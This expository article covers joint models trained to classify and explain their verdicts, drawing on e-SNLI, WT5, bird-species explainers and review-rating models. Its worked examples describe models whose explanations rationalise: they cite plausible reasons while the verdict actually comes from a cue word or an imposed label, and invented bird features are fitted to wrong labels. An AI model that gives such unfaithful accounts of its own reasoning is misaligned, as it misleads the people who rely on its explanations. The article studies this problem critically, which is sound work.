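# Training one model to classify and to explain its verdicts, and the risk that the explanation rationalises

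## How one model learns to give a verdict and an explanation, and how the two come apart

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a film review as positive or negative, or identify the species of bird in a photograph. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which compute their answers from millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer by reading those weights. One response is to train a *joint model*, a network that also writes out a reason for its answer. Researchers train it on examples that include both the correct label and a person's one-sentence explanation of it, so that it learns to produce both. The model's *verdict* is the category it chooses, whether or not it is correct, and its *explanation* is the text it gives as the reason for that choice.

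Much of this research uses a task called natural language inference. The network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, had crowd workers explain the labels in a collection of about 570,000 such pairs. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the premise and walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis. The label is contradiction, and the worker explained that someone who holds a stick is using their hands. Such collections multiplied quickly, and Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, counted 65 datasets of human explanations for language tasks.

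A worker who explains a label explains why it fits the two sentences. People want the network's explanation to describe what led the network to its verdict, but the usual training doesn't check whether it does. A network can reach the right label by relying on an incidental feature of the wording, then write the explanation a careful person would have written, and score well on both the label and the explanation.

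### Three ways of sharing weights, and one of keeping them apart

Camburu and colleagues built their joint model around a shared encoder, the part of a network that turns text into a list of numbers, or vector. The encoder produces one vector, u, for the premise and another, v, for the hypothesis. The model joins them into a longer vector, f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v], whose last two parts are the absolute differences and the products of u and v, entry by entry. A label head, which is a small classifier, uses f to output a probability for each of the three labels, and a text decoder uses f to write the explanation one word at a time. The label head and the decoder have separate weights, so they share only the encoder and its output, f. To connect the explanation to the label, Camburu and colleagues also gave the decoder the label as its first word. That word is the correct label during training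 but the label head's prediction at test time, so the decoder receives wrong labels only after training.

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, removed the separate head. They started from T5, a pretrained model that takes in text and produces text, and had it write the label as text too. The input for a film review begins with "explain sentiment:", and the target output is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". One decoder writes the label and then the explanation, with every weight shared. Because each new word depends on the words before it, the explanation depends on the verdict. If the input lacks the word "explain", the model writes only the label, so Narang and colleagues could mix examples with and without explanations.

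One can also call the same weights twice. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) put one prefix in front of the input to get a label from T5 and another to get an explanation. The result is a *label-conditioned explanation* if the call for an explanation includes the verdict, and an *input-only explanation* if it doesn't. Here too the two tasks share all their weights, but the model computes each separately. The call that writes the explanation starts again from the text, and at most the verdict carries over from the earlier computation.

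The alternative to all of these is a pipeline of two models with separate weights. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, compared a joint T5 of 220 million parameters with a pipeline of two T5s, 440 million in total. In the pipeline, one model writes an explanation from the input, and the other predicts the label from the explanation alone. This design is attractive because the input can affect the verdict only through the explanation. The idea is older than free-text explanation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had one component select a few phrases of the input and another predict from those phrases. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) kept that design, with separate parameters for the two networks.

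The selected passage may not explain the verdict, even when the verdict depends on it. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that the selecting and predicting networks may communicate through signals that a person would not notice. A selector could pass on a comma whenever a review is positive and a full stop whenever it is negative, and the predictor could reach the right verdict from punctuation that explains nothing. Free-text pipelines have another problem, because good explanations often make no sense without the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues give the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, and the predicting model has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without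 seeing the question. On one version of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human explanations, a model that read only the human explanation chose the right answer 68.63% of the time, compared with 80.84% for a model that also read the question.

A pipeline can also produce the verdict before the explanation. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) includes a format in which the explaining step receives the sentence pair and its label. Because the verdict comes first, it isn't based on the explanation. Joint models don't require the verdict to be based on the explanation either, so in all these arrangements any connection between the two has to come from training.

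### What the usual training rewards

The standard objective, in the notation of Hase and colleagues, is

L = αL_task + (1 − α)L_LM

Training adjusts the weights to make L small. Write x for the input, y* for the correct label and e* for the explanation that a person wrote. Then for a single example

L_task = −log p(y* | x)

L_LM = −Σ_t log p(e*_t | e*_1, …, e*_(t−1), x)

where p is the probability that the model assigns and e*_t is word number t of the human explanation. For label-conditioned explanations the label joins x on the right-hand side of L_LM. Both terms are small when the model gives high probability to what the dataset contains. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the label counts against the explanation.

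The two losses are weighted because an explanation involves a dozen or more word choices, whose losses add up, and a label involves only one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and each word of a twelve-word explanation a probability of 0.5. L_task is then about 0.11 and L_LM about 8.3, so nearly all of an unweighted sum would come from the explanation's wording. Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, while Hase and colleagues settled on 0.5. Both groups chose the value that gave the most accurate labels. Narang and colleagues use no α. They treat the label and the explanation as one string, and the loss on the string is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

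The weights affect L only through p, the probabilities that the model assigns to labels and words. If two models, A and B, assign the same probabilities to every label and every explanation on the training inputs, they therefore have the same L, whatever the value of α and however large the dataset. This is true even if A chooses its label by comparing the meanings of the two sentences and B does so by spotting one word, because L doesn't depend on how the model got from x to p.

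This argument shows that the loss cannot rank A above B, but not that training will produce them equally often. The result also depends on where gradient descent starts, the small steps it takes, and which solutions the architecture makes easier to reach. If training does favour the model whose explanation fits its verdict, that preference comes from these conditions and would have to be demonstrated case by case.

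Two programs can give the same answers by different methods, as when one multiplies six by seven with a stored table and another by repeated addition. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reviewed how researchers test explanations and found that many tests rely on what they call the Model Assumption, which equates making the same predictions with using the same reasoning process. If that were true, A and B could not both exist, and a loss on predictions would also be a loss on reasoning. The multiplication example makes the assumption hard to believe as a general claim. It is even less plausible on a fixed training set, because A and B need to agree only on the examples in the set.

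The human explanations do not solve this problem. The e-SNLI annotators wrote them before the model existed, after seeing the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues that people have no insight into how the model operates, so training on their explanations favours convincing text, whether or not it is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about supervision in general, arguing that if people could judge which explanation was accurate, they would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. The human explanation e* also argues for the correct label, so when the model's verdict is wrong, L_LM for an input-only explanation still rewards an argument for the label that the model did not give.

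### The failures and their names

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the verdict. It is *plausible* if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. This distinction follows Jacovi and Goldberg, who give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, worse than no explanation. They also think strict faithfulness is unreachable, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is and on which inputs.

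Three more terms describe specific problems in how a verdict and its explanation relate. A *mismatch* is an explanation that supports a different label from the verdict, as when the model answers "entailment" and then argues for contradiction. A reader can catch a mismatch without access to the model, because the output contains both the verdict and the explanation.

*Label leakage* occurs when a reader can recover the verdict from the explanation without seeing the input. It is very common in good human explanations. Hase and colleagues, using a T5 model as the reader, estimated that human explanations leak the label about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and about 85% of the time in CoS-E, and they do not count this as a defect. But leakage complicates testing, because a reader can guess the verdict correctly from an explanation that merely restates it, and the correct guess is then no evidence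 that the explanation carried any information about the reasons.

A *rationalisation* is a plausible explanation that supports the verdict with reasons that did not produce it. Unlike a mismatch, it cannot be detected from the text alone, because the explanation agrees with the verdict and may even be a correct argument for it.

The papers use "rationale" and "rationalization" in other ways, which can mislead. For Lei and colleagues, a "rationale" is a short, coherent piece of the input text that is sufficient for the prediction. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) still uses the word that way, and calls the task of picking out such pieces "selective rationalization". Wiegreffe and colleagues also apply "rationale" to free text. Wiegreffe and Marasović report the objection that the word implies human-like intent, and they call pieces of input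 text "highlights" instead. In *Rationalization* (2017), a paper on agents that describe their own actions, rationalization is a goal. The explanation should resemble what a human controlling the agent would say and give some insight into what the agent is doing, but it need not accurately reflect the agent's decision process. Hase and colleagues call a model "rationalizing" when its explanations depend on a label and "reasoning" when they depend only on the input. Both terms describe what the explanation depends on, so a "rationalizing" model in their sense may be faithful, and a "reasoning" model may rationalise.

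### An invented example

Camburu and colleagues note, from earlier work on the same sentence pairs, that certain words in the hypothesis tend to go with certain labels. "Outdoors" appears mostly in entailment pairs, while "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. They also trained one network to predict labels from the hypothesis alone and another to write explanations from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test examples, the first network got 66 labels right, and the second got 6.83 explanations right, counting partial credit. They find this encouraging because explanations are much harder than labels to produce from accidental patterns in wording. But the same results leave open the possibility that a joint model could take its label from these patterns and its explanation from a proper reading of both sentences.

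Suppose a joint model judges 1,000 sentence pairs, and each hypothesis contains a cue word that points to one of the labels. The cue and the content of the sentences point to the same label in 900 pairs and to different labels in the other 100. The model always chooses the label that the cue points to, but its explanations cite only the content.

A model that relies on the word "outdoors" as a cue for entailment will give that verdict for the premise "A boy climbs a tree in a park" and the hypothesis "A boy is playing outdoors". The verdict is correct, and the explanation "Climbing a tree is a way of playing" is a sound argument for it, but that argument had no part in producing the verdict. If the hypothesis is changed to "A boy sits still outdoors", the correct label is contradiction, but the model still predicts entailment because the cue is still there. An input-only explanation is based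 on the content and supports contradiction: "A boy who is climbing is not sitting still." A label-conditioned explanation has to support entailment, so it might read "A boy in a tree is sitting on a branch."

| | 900 pairs where cue and content agree | 100 pairs where they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | correct | wrong |
| Input-only explanation | supports the verdict, omits the cue | supports another label (mismatch) |
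| Label-conditioned explanation | supports the verdict, omits the cue | supports the verdict, omits the cue |

Input-only explanations mismatch the verdict in 100 of the 1,000 cases. Conditioning the explanations on the label removes every mismatch, but none of them mentions the cue under either arrangement, so anyone who counts only mismatches will wrongly conclude that the problem has gone. If the label-conditioned explanations for the 100 conflicting pairs are good enough to convince people, the number of rationalisations rises from 900 to 1,000. Label conditioning also removes the only visible sign that the verdict and the explanation had different sources.

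The standard objective captures part of this. The 100 wrong verdicts raise L_task, and if conflicting pairs are common enough in the training data, that may push the model off the cue. But if cue and content always agree in the training set, relying on the cue produces no wrong verdicts and so does not raise L_task. L_LM penalises a model that relies on the cue for explaining its verdicts faithfully. The faithful explanation would be something like "The hypothesis contains the word 'outdoors'", but no annotator wrote that sentence, and a model that puts probability on it takes probability away from the sentences that annotators did write.

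### Whether shared weights hold the two together

The case for optimism is that training is unlikely to produce the invented model, because a network that learns two related tasks tends to use the same parts for both. In *Multitask Learning*, the classic source, Caruana (1997) trained small networks on several tasks at once through a shared hidden layer. A network that learned to steer along a simulated road, and also to report features such as the position of the road's edges and centre, made 15.9% less steering error than the best network that learned steering alone. The benefit vanished when he randomly shuffled the training signals for the extra tasks, so it had come from the relation between the tasks. One of several mechanisms he describes is eavesdropping, in which a feature that is hard to learn from one task but easy to learn from another becomes available to the first through the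 shared layer.

He also trained one network with 64 hidden units on 120 artificial functions and measured how strongly each output depended on each hidden unit. He gave the network no information about which functions were related, but functions with more variables in common shared more hidden units, and functions with none in common tended slightly to use different ones.

Applied to joint models, the argument is that to write that a climbing boy is not sitting still, the network must have some internal feature for the conflict between climbing and sitting. Once the explanation loss has trained this feature, the network can also use it for the verdict. If the verdict and the explanation rest on the same features, the explanation may be faithful.

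Caruana notes that a shared layer also lets some hidden units specialise in one task or a few, and that other tasks can ignore those units by keeping the weights that connect to them small. A unit that detects "outdoors" could therefore affect the label without affecting the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues write that it is "not infeasible" for a large, overparameterized model to learn both to imitate human explanations and to label correctly without relying on shared information. Capacity is less scarce in a joint T5, which has hundreds of millions or billions of parameters for two tasks, than in Caruana's network, which had 64 hidden units for 120. Scarcity doesn't fully explain the benefit of sharing, since Caruana found that multitask networks kept their advantage even when he made them larger than all the single-task networks combined. But he measured that advantage in accuracy,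 and he says he was not concerned with the intelligibility of what the networks learned. A shared feature can improve the verdict on some inputs while a cue decides it on others.

Madsen and colleagues grant that a model which explains itself has an advantage over an outside explainer, since the same weights produce both outputs and the explanation could in principle draw on all the logic behind the prediction. But the standard objective doesn't reward the model for using that logic in its explanation. The sensible reading is that shared weights make a link between verdict and explanation possible, perhaps likely, but that experiments are needed to find out how strong it is in any given model. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran such experiments on T5 by disturbing the input and checking whether labels and explanations deteriorate together. They describe what they tested as necessary but not sufficient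 for faithfulness.

### What a loss would have to observe

A loss can detect rationalisation only if it measures something that differs between a model that used the content and a model that used the cue. The two models' outputs may be identical on a fixed set of inputs, in which case the difference has to be sought in their outputs on other inputs or in their internal computations.

Training could check the explanation against the inside of the model. A training procedure can compute the gradient of the verdict's score with respect to each input word, which measures how much the score would move if that word's vector changed slightly. For the boy in the tree, "outdoors" would get a large value and "climbs" a small one, while the explanation is all about climbing. A loss could penalise that discrepancy, but gradients are an imperfect measure. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite earlier work that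 found them unreliable for some datasets and architectures, and they checked them on their own models before relying on them. Even if the gradients and the explanation agreed, that would show only that the same words mattered to both outputs. An explanation can mention a word that mattered and still be wrong about why it mattered.

A tester can also examine how the model behaves when the input changes. The tester swaps "outdoors" for a word that points to another label, keeps the meaning of the hypothesis as close as the language allows, and runs the model again. In the invented example, the verdict flips in all 1,000 pairs, and none of the 1,000 original explanations had cited the word whose replacement flipped it. This procedure still uses only the model's outputs, but it compares them across two versions of an input that differ in a known way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related procedure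 called erasure, in which the tester deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes.

Changing the inputs cannot distinguish two models that behave identically on every possible input, like the two programs that multiply. For most purposes this hardly matters, because every word has the same influence on both models' verdicts, so an explanation that reports those influences correctly for one model also does so for the other. The practical difficulty is choosing what to change. Somebody has to suspect that "outdoors" matters before they can swap it, and deleting a word may leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data, so the verdict may flip because the sentence is damaged rather than because the word was important. A loss of this kind therefore covers only the cues its designers thought to vary, which is why the work on training models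 with inserted words starts from cues that the researchers planted themselves.

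## A bird classifier rewarded for explanations that identify the species

An auxiliary loss can also test only the explanation, not the model's internal workings. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to explain why a photograph shows a particular species of bird, and rewarded it when a second program could identify the species from the explanation alone. "This is a white bird with grey wings" gets little reward because it fits many species, while a sentence that mentions the western grebe's red eye should get more.

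The photographs come from a collection of 11,788 images of 200 North American species. People wrote five sentences for each image to describe the bird, so the training text contains no reasons for a classification. A description can explain a classification here only through the details it includes.

### How much the classifier and the generator share

Hendricks and colleagues started with a bird classifier that other researchers had trained on the same collection. It identifies the correct species 84% of the time. Its next-to-last layer turns a photograph into 8,192 numbers, the image features, from which the last layer computes the verdict. The text generator uses the same features and consists of two LSTMs, networks that process a sentence word by word and retain information from earlier words. The first LSTM takes the previous word as input. The second takes the first one's output, the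 image features and a vector representing the species, and computes a probability for each possible next word. The species is the correct label during training and the classifier's verdict at test time, so the output is a label-conditioned explanation.

What they call the relevance loss, L_R, is the usual loss for label-conditioned explanations, with a photograph in place of the text.

Hendricks and colleagues call their system a joint classification and language model, but they minimise their loss over the generator's weights only. The loss has no term for classifying the photograph, and the gradients stop at the image features, so the classifier gives the same verdicts with or without a trained generator on top of it. Accordingly, *Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification*, a page from the explainable AI toolkit XAITK, lists the explainer's input as an image and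 a predicted label.

This one-way arrangement does not reduce accuracy. It also rules out the benefit that Caruana found in multitask training, because training on the explanations cannot lead the classifier to use the features they mention. The generator and the classifier's last layer start from the same 8,192 numbers, but the loss does not reward the generator for picking out the ones that decided the verdict.

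Min, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Visual Representations with Texts for Domain Generalization*, later used the same reward and trained the image classifier and the explanation generator together, so the explanation loss did reach the classifier. They wanted a classifier that still works when the style of the pictures changes, for example from photographs to cartoons. Average accuracy on unseen styles was 57.0% with the generator and 56.1% without it, so training end to end gave the explanations a small influence on the verdicts. Removing another component, which pulls the image features towards an encoding of the human sentence, lowered accuracy much more, to 49.3%. Min and colleagues judged the explanations by their likeness to human sentences, which doesn't show whether the explanations describe what the classifier relied on.

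### Rewarding a whole sentence

The relevance loss scores one word at a time, but whether a sentence identifies a species depends on the whole of it. "Black" fits many birds and so does "red eye", while an all-black bird with a bright red eye is a bronzed cowbird. Hendricks and colleagues therefore trained a separate sentence classifier, which reads a human sentence and predicts the species, and then kept its weights fixed. For a generated sentence w̃ the reward is

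R_D(w̃) = p(C | w̃)

the probability that the sentence classifier gives to the correct species, C, after reading the sentence and nothing else. The generator is trained to minimise

L_R − λ E[R_D(w̃)]

where E is the average over the sentences it might produce and λ sets the weight of the reward.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot handle the second term. The generator draws each word at random from its probabilities, and a tiny change in a weight does not change "red" into something slightly different from "red". The reward for a given sentence therefore has no usable gradient with respect to the generator's weights. What does change smoothly is the probability of drawing that sentence. REINFORCE, an older method from reinforcement learning, makes use of this. The average reward is the sum of p(w̃)R_D(w̃) over all sentences, and the gradient of p(w̃) equals p(w̃) times the gradient of log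 p(w̃), so

∇E[R_D(w̃)] = E[R_D(w̃) ∇log p(w̃)]

The right-hand side is an average, so we can estimate it by sampling. In each training step, the generator samples a sentence, the sentence classifier scores it, and the procedure computes the gradient, the direction in weight space that makes the sentence more likely. It then moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. If one sentence gets a reward of 0.6 and another gets 0.02, the first moves the weights thirty times as far for the same gradient. Both updates favour the sampled sentence, but the probabilities of all sentences must sum to 1, so over many steps the sentences that identify the species displace those that don't.

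This reward encourages label leakage, as described in the previous section, because it is high when a reader can recover the label from the explanation alone. It also uses the correct label, whereas the simulators in later work are meant to predict the model's own verdict.

### What the reward changed

The sentence classifier recognised the species from 59.13% of the full model's sentences and from 22.32% of those written by a plain description model, which sees the image but gets neither the label nor the reward. With 200 species, guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. On human sentences it had not seen, the classifier was right only 22% of the time, far less often than on the full model's sentences.

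This could be because the human describers were not trying to tell species apart, or because the generator had learned the quirks of the program that scores it. Hendricks and colleagues call the measure unfair to models that did not train on it, and they rely on other measures. Class similarity measures how many word sequences a generated sentence shares with all the human sentences about its species, with rare sequences counting more. Class rank is the average position of the correct species when the 200 species are sorted by that similarity, so lower is better. They also asked two experienced bird watchers to rank the five models' sentences for 91 images, from best explanation (1) to worst (5).

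| Model | Generator receives | Reward | Class similarity | Class rank | Bird watchers' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | image | no | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Definition | label | no | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Definition with reward | label | yes | 48.8 | 15.5 | not ranked |
| Explanation-label | image and label | no | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | image | yes | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
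| Full model | image and label | yes | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

Adding the reward to a generator that has both image and label raises class similarity from 40.86 to 52.25, so the gain was not confined to scores from the program that computed the reward. The human evidence is weaker. Bird watchers gave the full model an average rank of 2.78, slightly better than the 3.11 they gave plain description, and they ranked the model with the reward but no label last. The conference version of *Generating Visual Explanations* adds a test in which five crowd workers read a sentence and picked the bird it described from two photographs. At least four of the five picked correctly for 56% of 200 birds when they read an explanation and for 52% when they read a description, a difference of eight birds.

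The definition models provide the most informative comparison. They receive the species label but not the photograph, so they write the same sentence for every bird of a species. Yet the bird watchers ranked plain definitions second, and a definition model trained with the reward reached a class similarity of 48.8, close to the full model's 52.25. A model can therefore achieve most of what these measures reward from the label alone.

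### When the label overrides the picture

Hendricks and colleagues tested how much the label matters by giving the generator wrong ones. They used photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, and asked for an explanation of each under all three names. When the cliff swallow was labelled a painted bunting, which is a brightly coloured bird, the model described "a red belly and a blue head", colours that are not in the photograph. When the oriole was given the same wrong label, the model described a red belly, a green head and a yellow throat.

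They take the red and yellow in that last sentence as a sign that the picture still had some influence, since an oriole is yellow-orange. But the model wrote exactly the same sentence for the real painted bunting. The cliff swallow is better evidence for their view, because the bunting label produced different words for that photograph. Three photographs show only that the label sometimes supplies details that the image lacks.

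In use, the wrong label comes from the classifier's own mistakes. Hendricks and colleagues examined some of these in the conference version and found that the explanations usually fit the image and mention features the bird shares with the predicted species. When the classifier mistook a great crested flycatcher for a gray kingbird, the explanation described a grey bird with a white throat and a long beak. For another photograph of a great crested flycatcher, which the classifier got right, the explanation began with the yellow belly and breast. A reader who sees only the first explanation sees only reasons to accept the wrong species. The main automatic scores don't measure how often this happens, because the researchers computed them on images the classifier got right, though they report the same trends over all images.

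Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, warn that if an attribute is frequent in a species, a model may learn to cite it "without even looking at the image". They keep the 2016 generator unchanged and add a filter. They draw 100 candidate sentences from the generator, discard those to which it assigns low probability, and split the rest into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face". For each phrase, a separate localisation model returns a region of the photograph and a score. A network called the phrase-critic combines these into one score per sentence, and the system outputs the highest-scoring sentence.

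To train the critic they needed sentences that are almost right. For each image they made ten false ones by altering attributes in a true sentence, for instance turning "red head" into "black head". The loss for a pair is

max(0, S_false − S_true + 1)

where S is the critic's score. It reaches zero once the true sentence scores at least one point higher than the false one.

Crowd workers then checked 2,000 test images. They found every phrase correct in 61.97% of the sentences chosen by the critic, compared with 52.10% of those chosen for fluency alone. (The paper's running text gives 59.67% and 51.49%.) The share of individual phrases that were correct rose only from 76.64% to 77.96%. So the critic removes many invented features, but more than a third of its sentences still contain an error. In one failure, the system describes a black-beaked bird holding a red fruit as having a red beak.

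The critic compares the sentence with the photograph, without any input from the bird classifier. This matters most for the paper's contrastive explanations, which are meant to show why the classifier did not choose another species. To explain why a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant, the system takes phrases typical of the cormorant, finds the one with the lowest critic score on the auklet's photograph, and negates it. The resulting explanation is that the bird does not have a long flat bill. This may be true even if the bill's shape made no difference to the classifier's verdict.

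### A shared encoder and the explanation factor

*Towards Explainable NLP* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2018) applied a similar idea to product reviews, in a model whose parts share more. An encoder turns the review into a vector. A predictor uses the vector to choose a star rating, and a generator uses it to write short positive, negative and neutral comments, which serve as the explanation. The base loss, L = L_p + L_e, adds a term for the rating to one for the comments, and both train the encoder. Liu and colleagues object that this loss does little to connect the two outputs, and that the comments seem independent of the rating.

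Their remedy again uses a classifier that reads explanations. They train it beforehand to predict the rating from the human comments, and then compute an "explanation factor" for each review S:

EF(S) = |p_classified − p_gold| + |p_classified − p_pred|

All three terms are probabilities of the correct rating. The main model computes p_pred from the review. The comment classifier computes p_classified from the generated comments and p_gold from the human ones. The first difference is small when the classifier gives the correct rating about the same probability from the generated comments as from the human ones. The second is small when the probability from the generated comments is close to the main model's own. The final loss adds L × EF(S) to L, so each review's loss is multiplied by 1 + EF(S). With invented figures, if p_gold is 0.8, p_pred is 0.7 and p_classified is 0.3, then EF is 0.5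 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the review counts almost double.

The factor penalises a mismatch between the explanation and the verdict when the verdict is right but not when it is wrong, which is when a reader most needs the explanation to show how the model interpreted the input. Suppose that the model gives the correct rating a probability of 0.1, while the human comments lead the comment classifier to give it 0.8. If the generated comments fit the model's mistaken view, p_classified is 0.1 and EF is 0.7 + 0 = 0.7. If they argue for the correct rating instead, p_classified is 0.8 and EF is 0 + 0.7 = 0.7. Every value in between also gives 0.7.

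Here too, most verdicts are wrong. On reviews from the website PCMag, with ratings from 1 to 5 in half steps, test accuracy was 42.58% without the factor and 43.67% with it, a gain of about 15 reviews out of 1,356. The comment classifier reached 46.73% from the human comments alone. On airline reviews, where five partial ratings for aspects such as seats and food serve as the explanation, accuracy rose from 38.06% to 39.20% with one type of encoder and from 37.06% to 39.02% with another. The wording of the generated comments also became closer to that of the human ones.

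Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers which model's comments fitted the rating better. The workers preferred the model with the factor in 51.37% of comparisons and the model without it in 42.38%, with the rest tied. The test used 100 reviews that both models had rated correctly, so the workers never judged an explanation of a wrong verdict. A comment that fits the rating can still be false. The model with the factor wrote "very affordable" about a monitor that the human reviewer called expensive.

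### A report and a good argument

Hendricks and colleagues claim only to justify the classifier's output, not to report how the classifier works. They distinguish justification, which sets out how the visual evidence is compatible with an output ("because it has red eyes"), from introspection, which explains how the model determines that output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"). They argue that justification may be more useful to people who know nothing about computer vision. The 2018 paper calls its explanations "rationalizations", and *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (2020) also categorises text explanations that pick out a class as rationalizations. Hendricks, Rohrbach and colleagues (2021), in *Generating visual explanations with natural language*, combine the generator and the critic. They keep the same two criteria, that an explanation should identify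 the class and fit the image, neither of which concerns the classifier's reasons.

The reward R_D(w̃) depends only on the sentence and the species, not on how the classifier reached its verdict. If one classifier recognises western grebes by their red eye and another by the water around them, a sentence about the red eye earns the same reward whenever both give the verdict "western grebe". The phrase-critic also accepts the sentence for both, because the eye is visible in the image. Yet the sentence is a rationalisation for the second classifier, since only the first used the eye to identify the bird. The generator can mention the red eye even if the second classifier's features don't record its colour, because it also receives the species label. A faithful sentence for the second classifier would be "there is water around this bird", which would earn a low reward because so many other species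 live on water.

The reward removes explanations that would suit almost any bird. It also discourages sentences that point to another species by scoring them badly. The critic then detects some of the described features that aren't in the photograph.

Telling the two grebe classifiers apart requires altering the classifier or its input. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) did both in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*. They object to generators conditioned on the image and the predicted class, including the 2016 model, because the generator has no information about the classifier's decision process. Their method finds the ten neurons that contributed most to a verdict, uses an existing tool to describe in a phrase the pattern that activates each one, and has a language model turn the phrases into text. The explanation can therefore describe the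 classifier's internal workings in everyday words, without mentioning filter numbers.

Wojciechowski and colleagues had people read an explanation and choose up to five matching neurons from a list of descriptions, then switched those neurons off. The verdict changed in 66% of cases for their explanations, against 20% and 19% for two systems that write plausible text from the image. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because its explanations draw on the same phrases as the list and so are easy to match. In another test, which did not use the list, annotators covered the parts of the image that an explanation mentioned, up to half of its area. The verdict then changed in 88% of cases, against 50% and 60% for the other two systems. The researchers still do not call their explanations completely faithful, because the ranking of neurons and the descriptions are both sometimes wrong.

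## Inference models trained on human explanations, and the contradictions found in them

The bird sentences were descriptions that researchers used as explanations. In e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, annotators instead wrote reasons for a label, so a network trained on them can learn what an argument for each label usually looks like. In the premise of one neutral pair, a woman stands behind a laughing child in a swing, and in the hypothesis, a young mother is playing with her daughter. The annotator explained that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother".

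### How the workers wrote their explanations

Camburu and colleagues gave the workers the correct label and had them highlight the words that seemed essential to it, then write an explanation using at least half of those words and some others to connect them. Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise of an entailment pair and at least one in each sentence of a contradiction pair, but in a neutral pair they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. The 6,325 workers supplied one explanation for every training pair and three for every validation and test pair.

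Some workers simply inserted both sentences into a stock phrase, such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]". Wiegreffe and Marasović report that Camburu and colleagues used a list of 56 such patterns to find these explanations, which made up 11% of the total and had to be redone. Camburu and colleagues then graded 1,000 explanations by hand and estimated the error rate at 9.62%. The rate was 19.55% for entailment, partly because workers often gave only one of several reasons that the label required.

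*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) raises a more basic objection to this way of collecting explanations. It calls an explanation "ecologically valid" only if the person who wrote it also chose the label. e-SNLI explanations fail that test because they justify somebody else's verdict, even before a network learns to imitate them. When the researchers asked annotators to label sentence pairs and explain their own choices, people sometimes chose the same label for different reasons.

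### Explaining after the verdict and before it

In Camburu and colleagues' joint model, the decoder receives the label before it writes the explanation. They also built an explain-first pipeline of two separately trained networks, in which the first writes an explanation and the second predicts the label from that explanation alone. The pipeline has two versions, the second of which adds attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder look back at individual words of the premise and hypothesis as it writes.

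They graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving partial credit, and counted only those the model had labelled correctly (80 pairs for the joint model).

| Model | Label accuracy on the test set | Correct explanations in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Label only, no explanations | 84.01% | none written |
| Joint model | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-first | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explain-first with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

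Adding explanations barely changed the joint model's accuracy, but about two thirds of the explanations it gave for correct labels were wrong. The usual automatic score, BLEU, measures overlap in wording with human text and would not have revealed this. The joint model's explanations scored 22.40, while one worker's explanations scored 22.51 when compared with those of two others.

The explain-first models' explanations look better, but their labels are about two points less accurate. Camburu and colleagues, however, chose the joint model's settings for label accuracy and the pipeline's settings for how well it predicted human explanations, so the order of the two steps may account for only part of the difference. Attention alone added more than 14 points to the explanation score.

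They conclude that when the explain-first model predicts a correct label, we can be more confident that it does so "for the right reasons". Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), is more careful. It treats a correct explanation as a correct argument for the dataset's label, and distinguishes this from a faithful account of how the model decided. It also notes that the joint model's decoder has no access to the classifier's inner workings.

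This distinction is easy to forget when reading an explanation. In one test pair, three young men in hoods stand in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The correct label is entailment. The joint model chose neutral, with the explanation that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean they are posing. Camburu and colleagues infer that the network missed "facing the camera" and therefore chose neutral. Their reading is natural but assumes that the explanation is faithful. The decoder had received "neutral" as its first word, and the explanation may omit the camera only because that was the easiest way to support that label.

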